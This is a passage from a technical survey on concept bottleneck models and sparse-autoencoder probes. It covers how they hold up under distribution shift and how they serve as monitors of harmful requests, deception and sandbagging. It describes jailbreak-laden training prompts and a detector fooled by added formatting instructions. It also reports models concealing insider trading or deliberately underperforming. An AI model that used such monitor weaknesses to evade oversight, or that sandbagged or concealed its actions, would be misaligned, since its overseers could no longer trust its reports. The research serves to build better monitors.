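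The backgrounds were still a possible shortcut. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a detector could in principle recognize "black wings" by learning the places where black-winged species appear. Looking at the wing is probably easier when many species share the concept, in line with Marty and colleagues' theory, but there are few places to learn for a concept that only two or three species have. This may be one reason the bottlenecks still misidentified nearly half of the birds. They got about 7% of the concepts wrong, roughly eight per bird, which is twice the rate on ordinary photographs.

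The bottleneck models also learned from 112 extra labels per photograph, an advantage unrelated to their structure. The natural control is a standard network that learns to predict the concepts as a side task. Koh and colleagues trained one on the original photographs, where it was the most accurate model, but they didn't report its results on TravelingBirds. So the experiment can't separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of the extra labels.

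### Medical images from other hospitals and patient groups

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) included a control of this kind in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*. They built ten tests from chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. In each test, the training images paired each diagnosis with a single group of patients, and the test images reversed the pairing. For example, all the positive X-rays in the training set might come from one hospital and all the negative ones from another, with the hospitals swapped in the test set. Other tests grouped images by sex, age, race, skin color, body part or patient position.

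Their method has four steps:

1. A search program finds medical documents about the diagnoses, and GPT-4 turns them into 150 yes-or-no concepts, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?"
2. A smaller language model reads the text that accompanies a separate collection of images and notes which concepts each text implies. For the X-rays, this collection has 377,110 images with doctors' reports.
3. Yang and colleagues train one simple detector per concept on those images.
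4. They train a linear label predictor on the concept scores, with a penalty that pushes each weight toward the sign that a language model considers medically right.

The last step resembles Dawes's formulas, in which experts contributed little more than whether each input should raise or lower the prediction. The table gives average accuracy for the bottleneck and three alternatives, including a *dense probe*, a linear classifier that can use every dimension of a network's activations. Each test has two equally common classes, so guessing scores 50%.

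| Model | X-rays, same pairing | X-rays, reversed | Skin, same pairing | Skin, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network | 96.7 | 17.0 | 95.6 | 47.6 |
| Dense probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 91.9 | 52.1 |
| Network trained on the concept data, without a bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 88.9 | 59.1 |
| Bottleneck | 89.7 | 58.8 | 86.0 | 70.5 |

A score far below 50% means the model followed the misleading cue. When the cue was the source of the X-ray, the fully trained network's score fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, while the bottleneck model's fell from 91.6% to 52.3%.

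The control, in the third row, is a network trained on the concept data without a bottleneck. On X-rays it achieved most of the improvement, which suggests that the data mattered more than the readable structure. The concept detectors had been trained on a collection in which nobody had tied the diagnosis to a patient group, and only the small label predictor was trained on the misleading pairing. On skin images, the bottleneck added another 11 points.

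On X-rays, the bottleneck's 58.8% is also not much better than guessing. It scored only 38.8% when the cue was age and 45.3% when it was the patient's position. The label predictor still learned from the misleading pairing. Medically sensible concepts may also be more common in old or bedridden patients, so the predictor can still infer age or position from them.

The concepts didn't have to come from textbooks. Yang and colleagues compared concepts from several sources, averaging accuracy over the familiar and reversed pairings. On X-rays, accuracy was 74.3% with concepts from the research database PubMed, 72.9% with concepts that GPT-4 proposed without any documents, and 72.0% with concepts from textbooks. On skin images, the three were within a percentage point of one another. The quality of the detectors mattered more. When they replaced the trained detectors with ready-made scores from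 an image-and-text network, an overall measure that also includes ordinary test data fell from 73.7% to 69.9% on X-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4% on skin images.

When the data was split randomly, the bottleneck scored 0.7 points lower than the dense probe on X-rays and 6.2 points lower than the fully trained network on skin images.

### When the detectors break

The later studies that found bottlenecks fragile mostly attached them to foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish three ways in which such a bottleneck can fail:

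- Noise or blur changes the concept scores even though the concepts themselves are the same.
- The concepts really do change, for instance because the background is now land instead of water, and the label predictor's weights no longer suit them.
- The list of concepts is incomplete, so that no label predictor based on it could work both before and after the shift.

The concept detectors can fail while the rule from concepts to label stays valid. Suppose the clinic trains a bottleneck model on chest X-rays with two concepts, an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, and the label predictor predicts heart failure if both are present. In the nursing home, technicians X-ray the residents lying down with a portable machine, which makes every heart look larger. The heart detector now gives a positive result for everyone, while the fluid detector still works.

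| Residents | Heart really enlarged | Fluid in lungs | Heart detector | Prediction from true concepts | Prediction from detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | yes | yes | yes | heart failure | heart failure |
| 30 | no | yes | yes | no heart failure | heart failure |
| 30 | no | no | yes | no heart failure | no heart failure |

If only the first 40 residents have heart failure, the rule is right about all 100 residents given the true concepts, but only about 70 given the detectors' output. A radiologist could fix all 30 mistakes by correcting a single concept, and would need to check only the 70 residents for whom the model predicts heart failure. If a new drug instead prevented heart failure in many patients with both signs, the rule itself would be wrong, and correcting the concepts wouldn't help.

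Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. (They use "faithfulness" to mean that a score matches the true concept, not that a summary matches a network.) They used artificial pictures of single objects in 36 classes, such as "red striped square", for which the exact rule from concepts to class is known. They trained the concept detectors on pictures that showed the same concepts but looked quite different, such as abstract patterns. The detectors got 98% of the concepts right on pictures like the training ones and 77% on the pictures of objects. The exact rule classified only 21% of the objects correctly when applied to the detectors' scores.

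A label predictor trained on the same faulty scores reached 100% accuracy because it had learned to compensate for the errors, so measuring label accuracy alone would not have revealed them. Average concept accuracy can also mislead. Other detectors got 70% of the concepts right, yet the exact rule still classified 99% of the objects correctly, probably because the scores had all shifted in one direction and kept their order.

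The pattern of mistakes in concept labels matters more than the number of mistakes. When Schmalwasser and colleagues trained detectors on concept labels with a random 25% wrong, the mistakes canceled out and the exact rule scored 98%. When the labels came from an automatic object detector, which repeated the same kinds of mistake, the rule scored 4%, barely better than guessing. They also found that the more easily a classifier could tell two sets of pictures apart, the worse the concept detectors carried over from one to the other, with a correlation above 0.9. Checking for this warning sign requires no concept labels for the new pictures.

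### Corrupted images

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three bottlenecks on ten corruptions that real cameras produce, such as noise, blur and dead pixels. All three bottlenecks use activations from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. The harshest corruptions cut their average accuracy from 70–75% to 27–35% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and from 75–78% to 16–29% on images of birds.

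The explanations changed even more than the predictions. At the harshest level, the concept with the highest score changed in at least 82% of images on average, although CLIP's activations still pointed in roughly the same direction. One reason is that the models rescale each score by how much it normally varies. In one cockatoo photograph, dead pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. That score normally varies by only about 0.00003, so after rescaling it fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model predicted an egret. The model still listed concepts to explain its answer, so a user would have had no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

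A dense probe on the same activations was more accurate than all three bottlenecks on both clean and corrupted images. With moderate corruption, the probe's accuracy on birds fell from 81.4% to 59.1%, and the best bottleneck's fell from 77.7% to 50.8%. On ImageNet, the probe and the bottlenecks all lost between 22 and 25 points. Adding a layer of readable concepts therefore didn't reduce the loss of accuracy on ImageNet, and it increased the loss on birds.

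Some concepts were much more stable than others. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each concept's score moved under corruption, removed the concepts whose scores moved most, and retrained the label predictor. This raised accuracy on corrupted images by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on birds. Removing the same number of concepts at random never helped, so the gain came from the choice of concepts. But the pruned bottlenecks were still less accurate than the probe, and the method requires knowing roughly what kinds of corruption to expect.

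### Information that leaks past the concepts

An incomplete list of concepts lowers accuracy even without a shift. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, report that a plain bottleneck with all 112 bird concepts was about as accurate as a standard network, at 71%. Its accuracy fell to 56% with a random quarter of the concepts. Developers therefore often add a bypass that carries information from the image to the label predictor without going through the named concepts.

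Yang and colleagues tested such a bypass on their X-rays by adding the output of an ordinary classifier to the same concepts they used in their own bottleneck. With the pairing reversed, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 30.6%, almost the same as the dense probe's 30.7%. So a model can have a full set of sensible concepts and still follow the spurious cue.

Information can also leak through the concept scores. In the clinic, the score for "chest pain" might be 0.93 for patients whose doctor ordered the second blood test and 0.91 for other patients with the same pain. A person would read both as "yes", but a label predictor could use the difference to infer whether the doctor ordered the test.

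Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained detectors for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" on data with no 4s or 5s, so the true answer was always no and couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a label predictor that used the detectors' probabilities was right 69% of the time, because those probabilities varied with the shape of the digit. The detectors were trained without odd-or-even labels, so sequential training doesn't prevent leakage. Rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't fully prevent it either, since even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can describe an image fairly well. Schmalwasser and colleagues similarly found that random concepts gave nearly the same accuracy as named ones on photographs of 100 kinds of object.

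Joint training makes leakage worse. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee models with only one concept each. For all ten concepts, the joint model predicted the arthritis grade better than the concept's true value did (errors of 0.44 to 0.50 versus 0.59 to 0.80), so the score must have contained something besides the concept. Independent bottlenecks had errors close to those of the true concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues also made heat maps of the pixels that affected each bird concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg, although they note that the heat-map methods may be at fault.

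In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace the underlying problem to training, which rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing other information. They add such a penalty. Without one, a person who reads the scores may miss part of what determines the label, and that part may be what fails after a shift.

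### Corrections after a shift

Corrections should help most after a shift, because a doctor can often still see a bone spur in an X-ray that is too noisy for the detectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by adding black and white specks to images and then correcting the concepts a few at a time.

In a plain bottleneck, a correction replaces a concept's score with a fixed number. Once a person has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives the same input for a noisy image as for a clean one, so it is equally accurate on both. In models with a bypass, the extra information remains after the corrections, and the noise has distorted it. Even with every concept corrected, these models were much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this "leakage poisoning".

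A bypass makes up for missing concepts on familiar data but interferes with corrections on shifted data. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model that shrinks the bypass when its detectors give uncertain predictions, as they tend to on unfamiliar images. On TravelingBirds with changed backgrounds and an incomplete list of concepts, their model was over 10 points more accurate than an earlier bypass model once every listed concept had been corrected. It didn't always recover the accuracy it had on familiar images.

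All of these corrections came from the dataset's own labels, which assumes an expert who never makes mistakes. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that in practice, corrections on medical images from new sources often require specialist knowledge and don't consistently improve accuracy.

### Concepts that describe the background

Choi and colleagues ran a test much like TravelingBirds and got the opposite result. They used Waterbirds, a dataset in which a model must tell water birds from land birds, and the usual background changes between training and test. Three bottlenecks built on CLIP scored about 98% or 99% before the shift and between 32% and 46% after it, which is worse than guessing. A dense probe on the same activations scored 54%.

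The likely explanation is the choice of concepts. All 112 concepts in TravelingBirds describe the bird because bird experts defined them. Choi and colleagues took their concepts from a general-purpose list, a language model or an automatic search. They mention grass and beach as typical concepts, and a label predictor that has a score for "beach" can use the background as directly as any other network. Someone could at least find "beach" in the list and delete it, and Marks was most hopeful about this use of readable features.

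Choi and colleagues instead adapt the bottleneck automatically, using unlabeled images from the new source. This raised accuracy on Waterbirds to between 61% and 63%. But the method trains the bottleneck to match the predictions of the dense probe and CLIP, and CLIP alone scored 61%. The improvement therefore seems to come from these two unreadable models. On a set of corrupted images, one bottleneck scored 90% and the probe 84%, but adapting the bottleneck lowered its accuracy to 85%.

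Bottlenecks sometimes beat the probe when backgrounds change. In another of Choi and colleagues' tests, on the Metashift dataset, the same three kinds of bottleneck scored 84% to 91% after the shift, while the probe scored 80%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, attribute such conflicting results to differences in the kind of disturbance, how similar the classes are and which concepts the model uses. They made small changes to artificial images and counted how often each model changed its answer. With 200 bird species, the bottleneck changed its answer more often than a standard network, though only one of the differences was statistically significant. With ten very different classes, both models almost never changed their answers.

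A concept bottleneck is therefore most likely to help when a spurious correlation from training no longer holds, provided that the concepts leave out the misleading cue, the concept detectors learned from data where the cue and the concepts vary separately, and no information reaches the output without passing through the concepts. A bottleneck alone offers little protection against noise or a new type of scanner, although a person can repair a plain one by correcting its concepts. Koh and colleagues cautioned from the start that they didn't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

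## Tests of readable features as detectors in language models

The builders of a concept bottleneck have to choose its concepts in advance, and usually have to label them in thousands of images. Sparse autoencoders avoid both jobs by finding features in a language model's activations without any labels. People name the features afterwards. A detector that uses only a handful of these features is a short and fairly readable rule about the model's internal activity, so it offers a direct test of the few-concepts hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, such a detector should hold up better on shifted data than a dense probe, which can use everything. (Neither detector is a distilled rule in the strict sense, because researchers fit both to true labels such as "harmful" and not to the model's outputs.)

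### Dense and sparse probes

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of a few thousand numbers, $h$, for every word or part of a word. A dense probe is a logistic regression on that list:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per number, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. The trained probe takes little compute to run, but a reader can learn very little from its thousands of weights.

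A sparse autoencoder first computes a much longer list of features, $z$, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $f$ sets most features to zero. In the standard version, training minimizes

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term penalizes lost information, and the second penalizes feature activity. In one autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, about 114 of roughly 131,000 features are active at a time. A person or a second language model names a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and describing what they have in common.

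A sparse probe uses only $k$ of these features. The usual recipe is short:

1. Average each feature over the harmful training prompts and over the harmless ones.
2. Keep the $k$ features whose two averages differ most.
3. Fit a logistic regression to those $k$ features.

Nobody reads the features' names at any step, so a feature for question marks is included if it separates the two classes well enough. The features are computed from the activations, so a sparse probe has no information that a dense probe on those activations lacks. Any advantage must therefore come from restricting the probe to a few features.

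### Harmful requests in new disguises

In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test on Gemma 2 9B. Their probes had to recognize requests with harmful intent, whether or not the model complied. The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different public collections. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying, such as a role-play set in a television show. Smith and colleagues also put harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words, and labelled those prompts harmless.

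The shifted prompts came from other collections, including one of harmless requests that sound toxic. They also included two jailbreaks that were not in the training data and two new innocent tasks, which were to repeat the text in capitals and to list synonyms for its key words. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted examples.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the shifted ones. The best single features could not even fit the training set. With around 20 features, the sparse probes were nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the shifted prompts. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. (With the dense probe at 0.999, the sparse probes had no room to win clearly. They did have room to tie.)

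In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on the rebuilt activations, $\hat{h}$, instead of $h$. These probes could use every feature, so a limit on $k$ can't explain their errors. Compared with a probe on the original activations, their AUROC was only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on shifted ones. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that hardly mattered until the data changed, much like the weak directions that Friedman and colleagues removed from their bracket matchers. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations reduced the drop on shifted prompts to 0.039 and closed about half of the gap between the sparse probes and the dense one.

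Smith and colleagues worry that features represent spurious patterns just as well as true ones, but they also suggest other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect list of features would not help. Or it may be simple, but the autoencoder has learned the relevant concepts only roughly or missed some of them. They guess that several of these are true. The experiment with rebuilt activations supports the idea that the autoencoder missed something, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

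The features did help to clean the data. Before the final test, Smith and colleagues inspected the features that best separated the two classes and found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They removed these differences before training either kind of probe. The dense probe would presumably have learned them otherwise, so the readable features contributed to its score of 0.999, even though it outperformed the probes that used them. Smith and colleagues think they might have found the same faults without an autoencoder, given more time.

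Marks replied that the experiment tests the few-concepts hypothesis more than it tests autoencoders, and that a fair test would let people approve some features or ban others. Marks and colleagues had done this earlier with a classifier of biographies that relied on gender. Once they knew about the problem, they could remove the gender features without any labelled data that separated gender from the intended answer. It later turned out that simply deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive. (GAVEL, a monitor covered in the next section, goes further by having people write the rules.)

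### More tasks and more kinds of shift

One task with a near-perfect baseline is weak evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained several kinds of detector on the activations, picked the best one on validation data and scored it on test data. Adding sparse probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score, and made no meaningful difference when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison on wrongly labelled data, sparse probes were no better than dense ones.

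For eight of the tasks, they also built a shifted test set, for instance by translating the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The sparse probes often did worse than the dense ones on these test sets too.

One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A language model had described one feature as "mentions of living rooms". The feature's AUROC was 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. The description was correct for the texts it was based on, and a person reading it would have had no reason to distrust it.

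In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported a better result for features across languages. They trained detectors for requests related to biological weapons, using prompts written by a language model. On a version of the prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded as strings of letters and digits, a detector based on features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one based on raw activations. On prompts written by people, the detector based on raw activations did slightly better. They ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

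The advantage depended on training the autoencoder on extra biology text and on using each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of its value at the end. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the second choice on 60 of their own tasks. Sparse probes that read only the end of the prompt had beaten the dense alternatives on 2.2% of tasks. Taking the highest value raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the dense probes could also combine information from the whole prompt. So a good part of the benefit came from reading the whole prompt. But these tasks involved no shift, and Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have Bricken and colleagues' data, so the result of 0.96 against 0.90 is still some evidence for features on shifted inputs.

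Bricken and colleagues also built small decision trees from the features. These trees are closer to the rules in earlier sections. One tree used only three features, all related to dangerous pathogens and how to spread or preserve them. The trees were less accurate than weighted sums of features but more accurate than trees built on raw activations.

Bricken and colleagues found that one feature their readable detector counted strongly toward "harmless" was a spurious cue. It responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italics, which mostly accompanied harmless requests in the artificial training data. The researchers added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, making 900 attacks, and both detectors rated almost all of them harmless. The dense detector had the same flaw, but the readable one made it possible to find. When the researchers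 instead looked for an attack by studying the raw activations with the largest weights, they came up with polite phrases that did not fool either detector very often.

Deleting the feature and retraining, an obvious fix, made the detector worse on most of the test sets and no better on the prompts written by people. Most of the artificial test sets contained the same misleading pattern, so a detector scored higher on them by using it, and an analyst who relied on those scores would have put the feature back.

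Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, chose a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They selected features using 2,000 questions about short passages. The best single features were right about 80% of the time on new questions of that kind, and dense probes about 90%. Results on other kinds of question were erratic:

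- On a similar set of reading questions, a few features matched the dense probe.
- On yes-or-no questions, the features did badly.
- On equations, some of which contained an undefined variable, several features and the dense probe did well.
- On questions about people who might or might not be celebrities, the dense probe did badly and a few features did fairly well.

These results are from one layer of the model. In an earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found features that worked well for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but these were not the features selected using the labeled training passages. Combining several of the selected features raised accuracy on familiar questions but did not improve on the best single feature elsewhere.

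### Directions chosen by their descriptions

Detecting deception leaves much more room for improvement than detecting harmful requests. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested dense probes on cases where a model falsely denies knowing how to do something dangerous. The AUROC was 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at another, so the probes usually rated the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Probes trained on the same kind of case, using the model's activations after a follow-up question, reached 0.94 and 0.95. Replacing the activations with an autoencoder's features made little difference overall.

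Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, came closer to what Marks had asked for, but had a language model do the choosing. They began with role-play scenarios in which Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model had a reason to lie. They then computed the principal components of its activations, which are the main directions of variation in order of size, and kept the first 100.

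Another language model then read the eight examples at each end of every component, described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It was told to give low ratings to surface cues and habits of wording. It described one component as denying or deflecting versus giving details, and rated it 6. Another, which an ordinary probe relied on heavily, got a 3 because it mostly tracked explicit uses of "No". No component scored above 6. Yoo and Skapars ran the rating twice, kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times, and trained a probe on those alone.

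They tested it on reports by a model that had traded on inside information and might hide the fact, and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The table gives the AUROC:

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen using labels from the test source | 0.929 | 0.832 |
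| Trained on the test source, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row is a ceiling because it uses labels that nobody would have for a new kind of deception. Choosing components by description closed 78% of the gap to that ceiling on the first test and 25% on the second. On a third test, the ordinary probe already did so well (0.874) that the choice of components made little difference.

The gain on the insider trading reports is large, and the choice used no data from the new source. But the result comes from one model, one training set and a test with 61 deceptive reports. The sandbagging probe still scores only 0.662, too low to be of much use as an alarm.

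### Directions and prompts chosen in advance

People can also use their knowledge before computing any direction. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a small Llama model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. Each character answered ten questions about what to disclose. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character and computed the three main directions along which the characters differed. They then reduced the activations from ordinary deception datasets to three numbers per example, one for each direction, and trained a probe on those numbers. They did the same for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

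Across ten datasets, the three-number probes usually did better than dense probes when trained on one dataset and tested on another. The gains were largest where dense probes had transferred worst. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the three-number probes sometimes did worse. The formula that Cranmer and colleagues extracted for dark matter showed a similar trade-off. However, some of the probe test sets are tiny, with as few as 22 examples.

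Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, kept the probe dense and changed its training examples. They gave Gemma 2 9B each simple factual statement as if it were the model's own answer, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They then trained a probe to tell the two situations apart, leaving out the last five tokens of each statement so that it would have to rely on signs of intent rather than on whether the statement was true.

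They trained 2,000 such probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of averaging over the text. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. A probe trained with general instructions about honesty had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets. It also flagged harmless fiction and, in one case, a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied.

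Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. The single probe that did best on validation data averaged 0.721. Picking the best type for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they used the test labels to pick, and the best of 16 probes will look good partly by luck. To test for this, they split each dataset in half and chose the best type on one half. The same type was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each type, and the matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 types.

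They conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them and build a probe for each. This falls short of a general deception monitor, because developers won't have a probe for a type of deception they haven't thought of.

### Which ingredient helps

Yoo and Skapars' probe had fewer dimensions than the ordinary one, each dimension had a description, and a language model had chosen the dimensions based on those descriptions. Any of these three differences could explain the improvement.

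Two controls count against the explanation that the chosen 19 components helped only by reducing the number of dimensions. A probe on the 19 components with the most variation did much worse than the chosen 19 on both tests in the table. And when Yoo and Skapars kept only the 13 or 14 components that the ordinary role-play probe weighted most heavily, the resulting probe transferred about as well as the ordinary one. These controls matter because using fewer dimensions could easily help on its own. The ordinary probe had thousands of weights and only 231 training examples, which is the situation in which equal weights beat regression. Mahadik and Skapars included similar controls, with random directions and with the main directions of the datasets themselves, but in their stated conclusions they compare the persona directions only with raw activations.

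Readability alone doesn't seem to help. The sparse probes of Smith and colleagues and of Kantamneni and colleagues used features that people can more or less read, but the probes showed no gain after a distribution shift. The feature descriptions are also less reliable than they look. One feature in Kantamneni and colleagues' study was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors" but detected Italian topics with an AUROC of 0.989.

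A readable feature may not be one of the model's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts held at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 on a standard measure of readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Sparse probes built on them scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for probes built on the fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of the four autoencoder designs tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although the reconstructed activations captured 71% of the variation. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which also uses artificial data, dense probes identified true features considerably better than the best autoencoder did.

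The few-concepts hypothesis may therefore be right, and current autoencoders too crude to show it. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue roughly this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once. They calculate that when 100 of a million concepts are active, a suitable nonlinear method can recover the active ones from about 920 dimensions, while a linear probe would need about 20,000. Many models have around 4,000, so a linear probe can work perfectly on familiar combinations of concepts and still fail on new ones.

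In their artificial data, autoencoders failed on new combinations as well. A slower method that works out the active features separately for each input succeeded almost perfectly with the true feature directions, but not with those an autoencoder had learned, so the main problem was the learned directions. Better directions might fix sparse probes, though Marks doubts that even perfect features would be enough. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's summary of their own study, gives one reason for such doubts. Some tasks may depend on many basic concepts, and only a dense probe can combine any number of them.

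Of the three possible explanations, the choice of directions has the best support. Natarajan and colleagues improved transfer without reducing dimensions or using readable features, by describing the intended behavior more precisely in the training instructions. In Yoo and Skapars's work, the 19 components that the language model chose also outperformed a probe on the 81 it didn't choose.

The experiment lacks an important control, a probe on 19 components drawn at random. The nine components that the ordinary probe weighted most were all among the 12 that varied most. The components that did best when chosen using test labels mostly varied much less. A random draw of 19 from the 100 components would include only two or three of the top 12, so it might avoid most of the misleading components without anyone reading a description. If random draws did nearly as well, reading the descriptions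 would have added little.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried selecting autoencoder features by their descriptions on three of the tasks where sparse probes had transferred badly. A language model that was told what kind of shift to expect ranked eight features by the relevance of their descriptions. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while using all eight worked best on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. Removing misleading features can't help much when the remaining ones, like the feature for living rooms, stop working on the new data.

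## Using readable rules to monitor a model in service

The detectors in the last section all did one job, which was to recognize a property such as harmful intent in a model's activations. A readable rule could also give a second opinion on the model's task, or predict what the model will do. Each job needs the rule to be right about something different:

| Job | Example in the clinic | What the rule has to get right |
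|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | The rule makes its own prediction of heart disease | The diagnosis, with mistakes unlike the network's |
| Predicting the model | The rule forecasts which patients the network will flag | The network's answers, including its mistakes |
| Detecting a property | A detector reads the network's activations for signs that it is using the test order | Whether the property is present, on new patients too |

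A rule can suit one purpose but not another. In the nursing home, the three-line rule works well as a second opinion but often fails to predict the network's answer. The one-line rule about the test order predicts every answer, so it is useless as a second opinion.

Rules can predict a model's output only if they match the model's behavior, and the simplified transformers described earlier often stopped matching their originals on new kinds of input. Prediction is probably also the least useful application of the rules once a model is in service, since the model's actual answer usually arrives a moment later. It helps mainly when an operator has to decide in advance which cases the model may handle alone. If a prediction is wrong, the operator learns that the rules describe the model incompletely, but not that the model made a mistake.

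### Disagreement as an alarm

For a second opinion, the simplest monitor raises an alarm whenever the rule and the model disagree. Suppose the question has only two possible answers. Let $d$ be the share of cases on which the two disagree, and $g$ the rule's accuracy minus the model's. On each disagreement exactly one of them is right, so the share of alarms on which the model really is wrong is

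$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{d}\right).$$

Half of the alarms are false if the rule and the model are equally accurate, and most are false if the rule is less accurate than the model.

Kodavanti and colleagues' breast-cancer experiment supplies realistic accuracies. After the shift to extreme patients, the network was right on 75.9% of cases and the distilled rules on 90.9%. Suppose they disagreed on 25%. The cases then divide as follows:

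| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule right | 70.9% | 20.0% |
| Rule wrong | 5.0% | 4.1% |

Four in five alarms are correct, and the alarms catch about 83% of the network's errors (20.0 of 24.1 percentage points). The monitor misses the other 4.1 points because the rule makes the same mistakes as the network.

On familiar patients, where the network is 100% accurate and the rule is 94.7% accurate, the same monitor flags 5.3% of patients, and every alarm is false. Most real streams of cases include both familiar and shifted patients. If 100 of every 1,000 patients come from the shifted group, the monitor raises about 73 alarms, of which only 20 are correct.

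The rate of alarms is more useful than any single alarm because it rises noticeably when patients shift. The clinic would expect about five disagreements among 100 familiar patients and about 25 among 100 shifted ones.

Someone also has to settle the disagreements. An operator who accepts the rule's answer after every alarm is using the rule instead of the network, with an error rate of 9.1%. If a doctor correctly decides the 25% of cases that are flagged, the only remaining errors are the 4.1% of cases that the rule and the network both get wrong.

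The number of errors the rule and the network share matters as much as the rule's accuracy. With the network at 75.9% accuracy and the rule at 90.9%, they could disagree on anywhere from 15% to about 33% of cases. At 15%, every alarm is correct, but the monitor catches only 62% of the network's errors. At 33%, it catches all of them, and 73% of the alarms are correct. Distillation works against the monitor because it trains the rule to copy the network's answers, including its mistakes. A directly learned rule is less likely to share those mistakes, although it may still pick up the same spurious cue.

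### GAVEL's named elements

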